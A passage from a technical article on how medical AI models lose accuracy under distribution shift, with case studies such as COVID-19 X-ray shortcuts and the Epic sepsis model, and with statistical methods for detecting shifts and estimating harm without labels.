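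They also edited the images directly, in one case swapping the left/right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Of 1,000 random swaps of patches the same size, at most four had a bigger effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but they show that the network responded strongly to details with no medical meaning.

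Collecting both groups from the same region did not solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data instead, the networks again did well on internal test data and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years, so the source still predicted the label. Training methods that try to remove signals of the source cannot solve this, because source and label overlap so completely that removing everything that identifies the source would also remove everything that identifies the disease.

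External tests can miss some shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in the new hospitals as well as the old ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the models' performance disappeared in Spain, which supports much of that claim, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

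Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect one kind of difference at a time, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the study didn't test for. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), shortcut learning was a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models.

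Heat maps can reveal that a model relies on a corner marker, but a good heat map is little evidence that the model will work at another hospital. The mammogram model from Duke learned from radiologists' outlines to concentrate on the lesion. Moffett and colleagues measured how much of its strongest activity fell inside the area a radiologist had marked, and found 94% at Duke, 100% at Emory and 92% in iCAD's images. Its AUC for judging margins still fell sharply on images from both outside sources.

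### A sepsis alarm with a different definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

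Part of the disagreement was about how sepsis was labeled. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan health-policy institute IHPI, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and not useful to doctors. Hospitals enter billing codes for payment, so a model can predict them well and still be poor at warning a nurse that a patient is becoming ill. The developer tested the model against a different definition of sepsis from the one the hospital needs. This is a concept shift, and more training data labeled with the same codes would not remove it.

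Another likely cause was an input that reflected what doctors had already done. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotic orders as a predictor may have contributed to the poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the order is a good clue in past records but comes too late to be much help as a warning. Its meaning also depends on how readily doctors at each hospital prescribe antibiotics.

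The original model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. Wong and colleagues ran it in the background at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. They used the same clinical definition of sepsis at all four, so differences in definition cannot explain the spread. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in earlier studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model was a form of logistic regression with the same fixed weights everywhere, so mismatch is not limited to large neural networks.

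Epic's second version did much better. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. In 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured at three sites. Local training probably helped, but Epic also changed the label and the type of model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

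The new version still needs a different alarm threshold at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because many of its sepsis patients score between 14 and 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was rare there, so a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

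### How common the drops are

Most published radiology models do somewhat worse on outside data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms that had been tested on both internal and external data. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the algorithms (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The studies used different measures, including AUC and sensitivity, so a drop of 0.10 does not mean the same thing in every study.

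About half of the algorithms therefore lost less than 0.05 or nothing. The reviewers found no feature of a study that predicted the size of the drop, so a developer cannot tell in advance how much performance a new model will lose. The true drops may be larger than these figures, because researchers whose models failed elsewhere may not have published the result. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about models that score higher on outside data, since leaked training examples or an unrepresentative test set could be responsible. Many of the outside datasets were small, so some of the drops and gains will be due to chance.

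Changing only the scanner seems to have a moderate effect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol were tested on another's, their AUC fell by 0.05 on average. The average fall in AUC for predicting malignancy was 0.12 for the three mammogram models from Duke, which were tested with different patients, machines and case selection all at once.

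Some recent models have failed completely on data from a new source. *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise* (Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham, 2026) describes a network designed to cope with the grainy noise of ultrasound. It stayed accurate on images from the original dataset with artificial noise added, but this did not protect it against a real change of source. On a separate public dataset, its accuracy at telling benign from malignant lumps fell from 93.9% to 54.0%, and its AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.471, which is no better than guessing. Some of the fall is probably due to overfitting that the internal test did not reveal, because the training collection had no patient identifiers and images of one patient may have been in both the training and internal test sets.

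A model can also fail a particular group while its average score remains fairly good. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of a model that estimates health risks in pregnancy from measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose. The model had learned from Asian benchmark datasets, and the researchers tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

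| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity, with specificity at 80% | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |

Despite a respectable-looking AUC of 0.865, the model would now miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women instead of 4, and its predicted risks were off by 23 points on average. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was only 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), and the model flagged two-thirds of those not at high risk.

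The choice of training data mattered, with models trained on one public collection scoring 0.920 in Nigeria and models trained on another scoring 0.816. Logistic regression kept more of its performance than the complex ensemble, although simpler models had not helped with COVID-19. The subgroup figures are rough because there were only 382 records.

### Models that held up elsewhere

Some models lose little accuracy on outside data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists internal and external results for models that detect the disease from various kinds of data. An MRI model was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate on scans from a hospital in Jammu, and a model that combined several kinds of data fell from 97.5% to about 96% on two outside collections. One EEG model fell from 92.5% to 90.2%. The large drops were mostly in models of speech and handwriting.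 A voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups, and a handwriting model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when it was tested on a language absent from its training data. Language is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the list is too short to establish it.

The highest scores in that list need checking before anyone treats them as a success. One EEG model reportedly scored 99.7% on internal data and 99.9% on external data. Scores like these can arise when the same patients appear in the training and test data, as in the EEG study by Del Pup and colleagues. This overlap can affect an external dataset too if a team also trains on it. An external score can also be higher for a legitimate reason, as Zech and colleagues point out. A model developed on noisy labels and every available image may do better on an outside set of clear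 cases that a doctor has picked and labelled by hand, but the cases in a clinic will be less clear.

Two other reviews found similar average results with and without external validation. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) reviewed models that detect macular degeneration from retinal photographs. Pooled sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94% in the nine studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in the five without, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found a sensitivity of 90% in nine studies with external validation and 92% in twenty without.

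These averages compare different models in different studies, so they can't show how much any one model lost. Teams with a strong model may also be more willing to test it elsewhere. The lupus review's prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, gives a better idea of the risk. Sensitivity under external validation averages 90%, but the interval runs from 32% to 99%. A hospital considering such a model could get one that detects nearly all patients with lupus or one that misses two-thirds of them.

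### What a trial in the target population settles

A randomised trial can answer the hospital's question directly by comparing care with and without the model among the patients it is meant for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports such a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with the help of AI, and two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without it.

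Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial avoids several problems of the studies above. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, so differences in age, machines or cancer rates between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. Cancers found after a negative screening count as misses, so the labels depend less on a radiologist's opinion. The trial also measured how well radiologists did with the system, whereas an AUC measures only how well the system ranks images. The benefit to these women would be real even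 if the AI used some peculiarity of Swedish scanners as a clue.

That same possibility limits what other countries can conclude from the trial. A screening programme with different scanners or younger women would have different data, and one with only one radiologist per mammogram would compare the system against a different baseline. The Swedish result is a good reason for such programmes to test the system, but they would still have to measure its performance on their own patients, and again after a change of scanner or software.

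## Testing for a shift without labels from the new setting

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model has new images from the first day, but confirmed diagnoses may take weeks, and radiologists' labels cost money. The hospital can still use the unlabelled images to check whether the new inputs differ from the old ones. A two-sample test checks whether a sample of source inputs and a sample of target inputs could have come from the same distribution.

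The test starts from the assumption that the source and target samples come from the same distribution, so that P(X) is the same in both. It then gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. At the usual 5% level, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected shift, so the test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. A higher p-value does not show that the distributions are the same, because the samples may have been too small to reveal a difference. The chance of detecting a real shift, called the test's power, grows with the size of the samples and of the shift.

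### Three steps from images to an alarm

Two-sample tests lose power when each example consists of thousands of pixel values. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore reduces each example to a few numbers, tests those numbers, and corrects for running several tests.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces an image to a few weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to keep as much of the variation between images as possible. For CIFAR-10, 32 of these sums keep about 80% of the variance. Another option is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. The test then uses the list in place of the image.

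The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the samples on one number at a time. Let F_source(z) be the share of source examples with a value of at most z, and F_target(z) the same share for the target. The statistic is the widest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

Suppose 30% of source X-rays and 45% of target X-rays get a pneumonia score of at most 0.1, and no other score has a wider gap. Then Z is 0.15. With n examples in each sample, Z must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the 5% level. A Z of 0.15 is therefore not significant with 100 X-rays from each hospital, where the threshold is 0.19, but it is with 200, where the threshold is 0.14.

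A team that keeps 32 components has to run 32 KS tests. If the tests were independent and each used the 5% level, at least one would give a false alarm 81% of the time when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the team reports a shift only if at least one p-value falls below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less however the components are related, but the stricter threshold also misses some real shifts.

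Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once and needs no such correction. It uses a measure of similarity between two examples, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they get further apart. With m source examples x and n target examples x′, the estimate is

MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) / (mn)

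The three terms are the average similarity within the source, the average similarity within the target, and twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel out on average.

To judge whether an MMD value is large, the team can use a permutation test, which pools the two samples, repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the value each time. If only 2% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original, the p-value is about 0.02. The shuffling must keep related samples together. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) kept the four images from each mammography examination in the same group. Splitting them up would make the shuffled groups too alike, and the test would then flag ordinary differences between patients as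 a shift.

### Testing the model's own outputs

The classifier already in use can also reduce the dimension of the data. It gives each image a probability for every class, and the team runs one KS test per class on those probabilities. With ten classes, each test uses a significance level of 0.005. This method, known as black box shift detection, needs no extra training and works with any model that gives probabilities.

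Comparing the model's outputs works well for detecting label shift because the model predicts a disease more often when it is more common. The imaginary pneumonia model from the prevalence example would flag 34% of X-rays at the hospital where pneumonia is common, but only 11% at the one where it is rare. With 100 X-rays from each hospital, a test would nearly always detect that difference. The same outputs can also help estimate the new prevalence. But Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a new scanner can change the outputs in much the same way, so an alarm does not identify the kind of shift.

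### Training a classifier to tell source from target

A domain classifier predicts whether an example came from the source or the target sample. The team takes equal numbers of source and target examples, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier will get about 50% right, the same as guessing. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presents this method as a simple but little-explored kind of two-sample test.

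Whether a given accuracy is significant depends on the number of held-out examples. A classifier that guesses gets n/2 out of n examples right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. With 200 examples, 58% is 116 correct, which is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean of 100, and a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 50 examples, 58% is 29 correct, which is only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean of 25, and the p-value is about 0.32. With 50 examples, the classifier would need to get 33 right, or 66%, for the result to be significant.

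The two halves must not share patients. Otherwise the classifier can score well above 50% by using features specific to individual patients, even if both samples came from the same hospital.

Training the classifier uses up examples that the other tests could use for the comparison. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) argues that classifier tests are unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and that counting right and wrong answers is too coarse to give much power. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, instead compare the classifier's average raw score on held-out source and target images, so a confident correct answer counts for more than a barely correct one.

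The domain classifier's advantage is that its most confident examples help people see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits supposedly split at random. Many of the images that the domain classifier classified most confidently were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A KS comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 0.05/784, which is corrected for the 784 pixels. The difference did not noticeably harm the digit classifier.

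The examples that a domain classifier labels most confidently can also mislead, because the classifier uses whatever separates the samples most easily. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize hospitals was in effect a domain classifier. A team looking at the images it labeled most confidently might notice the metal markers and miss a difference in the patients.

### Which shifts the tests detect, and with how many examples

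Rabanser and colleagues compared the methods mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered only the target images, by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging them, removing some images of one class, or making tiny adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Some shifts combined two of these. They varied the strength of the noise and of the movements, altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and repeated each test on five random splits. The table shows the share of all simulated shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

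| Method | 10 target examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on the predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, even for shifts that changed only the appearance of the images. The chi-squared test uses the same classifier but discards the probabilities and only counts how often each class is predicted, which is why it reached 46% at 1,000 examples, compared with 70% for the KS tests. MMD took too much computation to run on 10,000 examples because it compares every pair of examples.

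These averages depend on the mix of shifts, and individual results varied widely. When every target image was a zero and some were also rotated or moved, the best method detected the shift every time with 20 examples. It detected weak noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 examples. Its detection rate passed 50% with 20 examples for large shifts, 500 for medium ones and 10,000 for small ones. Shifts were also harder to detect when fewer images were altered. With 50 examples, the detection rate was 24% when 10% of the images were altered and 52% when half were.

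*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) closely reproduced the original measurements, with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. But averages across datasets can be misleading. With 1,000 examples, the paper's three tests detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10.

### Tests on medical and aerial images

The domain classifier did much better on 130,486 photographs of the retina. Koch and colleagues compared it with KS tests on a disease classifier's outputs and with a version of MMD that uses a trained network to measure similarity. They created shifts by limiting the target sample to photographs of adequate but not good quality, to patients with other eye diseases, to one sex or to one ethnic group. With 500 training and 500 test images from each of the original and shifted datasets, the domain classifier detected the quality and disease shifts every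 time. The KS tests also detected the disease shift every time, even with only 100 test images.

This ranking is largely consistent with the earlier one, because Koch and colleagues gave the domain classifier separate training images in addition to the test sample, whereas Rabanser and colleagues split a fixed sample in two for training and testing. A hospital with thousands of unlabelled images has enough data to train a domain classifier, but one that wants a warning after the first hundred patients is better off testing the model's outputs.

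Subtle shifts took far more data to detect. A change to female patients only is subtle because human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Only the domain classifier could reliably detect this change, and it needed 30,000 training images from each side to do so 79% of the time. Detecting a change to photographs too poor in quality to interpret took only about 150 images from each side.

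Output tests and feature tests detect different shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues compared them on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating shifts by resampling real images. For the feature tests, they ran MMD on the internal features of various networks. Output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, of which feature tests found fewer than half on average. But on chest X-rays, output tests found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also detected only 25% of scanner changes in 250 mammography examinations, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The best features came from networks trained without labels, probably because training for a diagnosis discards details that don't help with it.

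Combining the two tests, with a Bonferroni correction, detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind with 1,000 images. To identify the kind of shift, Roschewitz and colleagues also estimated the new prevalence, resampled the source images to match it and repeated the tests. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed; otherwise, prevalence explains the shift. With 1,000 test images, this correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of shifts that combined prevalence and image changes. The method only chooses among these kinds of shift, so it could mislabel any other kind.

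In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared tests on a network's internal features with tests on its outputs. They first changed the features of two chest X-ray networks without changing any of the 18 outputs. With 200 images in each sample, MMD on the features detected the change in all six trials, and MMD on the outputs detected it in none. When they instead blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the X-rays, the feature test detected 97% of the changes and the output test 52%. The output test was more sensitive when they directly shifted the outputs of two other networks by a small, medium or large amount. It detected the medium and large shifts in both networks, while the feature test missed all six shifts.

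The shifts in these studies were artificial. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital system. They repeatedly compared 500 recent chest X-rays with 500 earlier ones, using MMD on features and outputs together. The test detected the shift after a delay, while the model's average AUC barely changed.

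They also replaced part of the target sample with X-rays from a single group of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, replacing 5% with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but the test needed 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With 500 in each sample, even replacing half with X-rays of men never brought the p-value below 0.1. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so its test could come too late to be useful.

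Differences between whole datasets can be much easier to detect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to classify aerial photographs. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on photographs from an independently collected dataset. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is similar to the KS test but uses the whole gap between the curves instead of only its widest point, often detected the shift from batches of only 16 photographs. Other tests needed larger batches.

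### What the tests miss

No test on unlabelled inputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis, because the input distribution P(X) stays the same, and so do the distributions of any features and model outputs calculated from the inputs. Detecting the shift requires some new labels or knowledge that the definition has changed.

Reducing each example to a few numbers can also hide a change in the inputs. When Badea and colleagues kept 64 components of the networks' features and made a change entirely outside them, the feature test detected it in none of six trials. Keeping 256 components instead of 64 raised the detection rate for altered X-rays from 93% to 98% in a repeat analysis, but a change could still fall outside the 256.

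How well a test detects adversarial changes depends heavily on which numbers it compares. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, two versions of the KS test detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 examples, and MMD detected 7%. Such changes leave the overall distribution of each pixel almost the same. When Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests on the classifier's probabilities, they detected 83% of adversarial shifts across MNIST and CIFAR-10, which means at least 66% on CIFAR-10 alone.

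The test statistic can miss changes too. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial images differed clearly from ordinary ones in how widely their features were spread, yet the MMD values for the two largely overlapped. MMD's power also fell from 91% with batches of 100 adversarial images to 59% with batches of 20.

Tests on whole samples are also poorly suited to finding a few odd images among many normal ones. Methods that score each image separately can respond immediately, but they separated the two aerial datasets only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

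### Why large samples flag harmless differences

With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. To detect a significant difference, a domain classifier needs 66% accuracy on 50 held-out examples but only 51% on 10,000. The KS test's threshold falls from a gap of 19 percentage points with 100 examples in each sample to 2 points with 10,000. Two hospitals, or two months at one hospital, will nearly always differ by that much in something. The p-value measures the evidence that a difference exists, which can be overwhelming even when the difference is trivial, as with the lean of MNIST's sixes.

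Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a hospital that runs an independent test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one. A stricter level reduces false alarms but also reduces power, so real shifts take longer to detect, and the hospital has to decide how much delay it can accept.

It is sensible to fix the sample size in advance and report the size of the difference next to the p-value. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) used MMD to measure how much random batches of tissue images from three reference hospitals differed from the full reference set, and took the average as a baseline. MMD for two new hospitals was about 25 times as large. Random batches reflect only sampling variation, so batches from different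 weeks would make a fairer baseline for ordinary change at a hospital. A shift this large does not necessarily do harm, since the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose slightly at the other.

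## Measuring the harm and finding its cause

A two-sample test can show that a hospital's X-rays have changed, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. The hospital cannot tell this from unlabelled X-rays without assuming something about the labels. As with the new definition of sepsis, the correct diagnosis for the same image can change, so a model can start making mistakes without any change in its inputs or outputs.

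### Where the harm comes from

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a short formula for the harm. Write p₀(x, y) and p₁(x, y) for how common an input x with label y is in the source and in the target, and let r(x, y) = p₁(x, y)/p₀(x, y). Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

source accuracy − target accuracy = average over source cases of (r(x, y) − 1) × ℓ(x, y)

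The formula follows because averaging r × ℓ over the source gives the target error, and averaging ℓ alone gives the source error. It requires that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source.

Cases that the model gets right add nothing to the error, because ℓ is 0 for them. Suppose a model gets 10% of source cases wrong. If those cases become twice as common, the error rises to 20%. If an equally large group of correctly classified cases doubles instead, replacing other correctly classified cases, the error stays at 10%. Both shifts move the same share of cases, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm.

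Harm is undetectable because ℓ depends on the labels, and the same inputs can come with different labels. The formula is an identity and does not prove this by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this by switching the labels in ten datasets without changing the inputs. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, a detector that used no labels from the new data did no better than when nothing had changed. On the tenth, the sampling had also slightly altered the inputs.

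Detectors also raise alarms when a shift does no harm. On one shift in census data, the model's accuracy at predicting income rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of 15 existing methods raised an alarm almost every time. The shifted data covered women, who had high incomes less often in these records, so predictions of low income were right more often.

### A detector with two gates

Nguyen and colleagues designed their own detector for tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The detector briefly retrains the model's final layers to keep its predictions correct on a small labelled set from the source while changing its earlier predictions on the new batch. These two aims conflict if the new batch resembles the source, which keeps the loss on the labelled set high. The loss falls if the batch looks different, because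 the aims then conflict less. The detector repeats this on 50 source batches and raises an alarm if the new batch gives a lower loss than about 95% of them.

This gate responds to any difference in the inputs, so the researchers added a second one that tests for a drop in the model's confidence. It takes the average probability the model gave the correct label on source examples and subtracts the average probability of the label it rated most probable on the new batch. The combined detector raises an alarm only if both gates do.

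The researchers tested it on seven harmless shifts and eight harmful ones, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. With the second gate, the detector stayed silent on 83% of the harmless batches, up from 50%, and still detected 77% of the harmful ones, down from 80%. On hospital readmission records, the first gate always raised a false alarm and the second always stopped it. On a bank's marketing data, the share of batches on which the detector stayed silent remained at 23%, because the model became much less confident even though its accuracy hardly changed.

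The confidence gate did well without the first gate. Averaged across the study's results, it stayed silent on 76% of harmless shifts and detected 97% of harmful ones. Adding the first gate raised the silence rate by 7 points but lowered the detection rate by about 20. The first gate's advantage is that it limits false alarms when nothing has changed, however unreliable the model's confidence is. The confidence gate assumes that a model becomes less sure when it makes more mistakes, so an overconfident model could silence a real alarm.

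### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the new error rate. The confidence-threshold method uses labelled source data to set a threshold. If the model gets 10% of source examples wrong, the developer finds the confidence level that 10% of source examples fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of target examples fall below 0.7, the estimated target error is 18%. The method assumes that the number of low-confidence cases still matches the number of errors in the target data. This assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong, as a network might be if it diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's metal marker.

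Another method trains two copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points and counts how often they disagree on the target data, using the second copy's predictions in place of the missing labels. Suppose that 70% of the images that 70% of copies call a cat are cats, and likewise for every other label and percentage. Then two random copies agree with each other as often, on average, as either agrees with the true labels. But copies trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and agree on wrong answers.

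*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor based on disagreement between predictions. D3M trains the model's last layer to give a range of plausible outputs for each input. It draws many sets of predictions from that range and finds the set that differs most from the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than on nearly all of a series of batches of source data. D3M needs no training data after deployment, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records. The proofs that D3M catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones depend on assumptions about how the inputs and the true labels change.

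*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy estimators on 18 groups of shifted image test sets. The last column shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates.

| Method | Main assumption | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies | Copies disagree as often as they are wrong | 14.9 points |
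| Reweighting labelled source examples to resemble the target | The relation from input to label is unchanged, and the source covers the target | 13.8 points |
| Average confidence | Confidence equals accuracy on the target | 12.3 points |
| Confidence threshold | Low-confidence cases stay as common as errors | 8.5 points |
| Outside reference model | The outside model makes different mistakes | 6.5 points |

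The errors vary widely around these averages. One version of the threshold method was off by 2.5 points on some test sets and by 19.5 on others, and disagreement was off by anywhere from 6 to 31 points. Without target labels, a team cannot tell how large its own error is. Estimating target accuracy from its straight-line relation with source accuracy has the same weakness, because finding the line takes labelled target data.

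Li and colleagues' own method has the smallest average estimation error in the table. It uses CLIP, an image–text model trained on a very broad collection, and rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and scores how well the classifier agrees with the result. A threshold set on source data is used to convert the scores into an estimated error rate.

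CLIP's knowledge does not help everywhere. On handwritten digits, the method's estimate was off by 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. Replacing CLIP with random probabilities raised the average estimation error only to 8.1 points, so much of the method's accuracy comes from its other steps. A variant that used SigLIP, another image–text model, with its built-in scaling had an average error of 5.7 points.

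### What local labels buy

Fifty correctly labelled cases, drawn at random from the target, would do about as well as that best variant. Even at a true error rate of 50%, where chance has the most effect, the measured rate would be off by about 5.6 points on average. For a model with a 10% error rate, 200 independent cases give a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 50 cases would give about 8 points and 800 about 2. A hospital that expected a 10% error rate and measured 20% on 200 cases would have strong evidence of harm, but if it measured 12%, it could not tell whether anything had changed.

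This arithmetic applies only if the hospital picks the cases at random. The labels it gets without extra effort are often for unusual patients, such as those whose lesions looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so it would also have to label some cases that nobody worried about.

A random sample can still contain too few sick patients. In the NIH collection, where 1.2% of chest X-rays showed pneumonia, 200 random X-rays would include two or three cases. That sample is large enough to estimate the overall error but has too few cases to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. Finding 50 pneumonia cases would take about 4,200 X-rays.

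### Monitoring with a few labels

A hospital can combine a small supply of labels with its many unlabelled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, then use the real labels to correct for its mistakes. Their estimate for a yes-or-no measure of error is

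estimated error = η × (share of unlabelled cases where the deployed model differs from the guessed label)
+ (share of labelled cases where it differs from the true label)
− η × (share of labelled cases where it differs from the guessed label)

The number η sets how much weight the guessed labels get. The two terms that use them cancel on average, so bad guesses do not bias the estimate.

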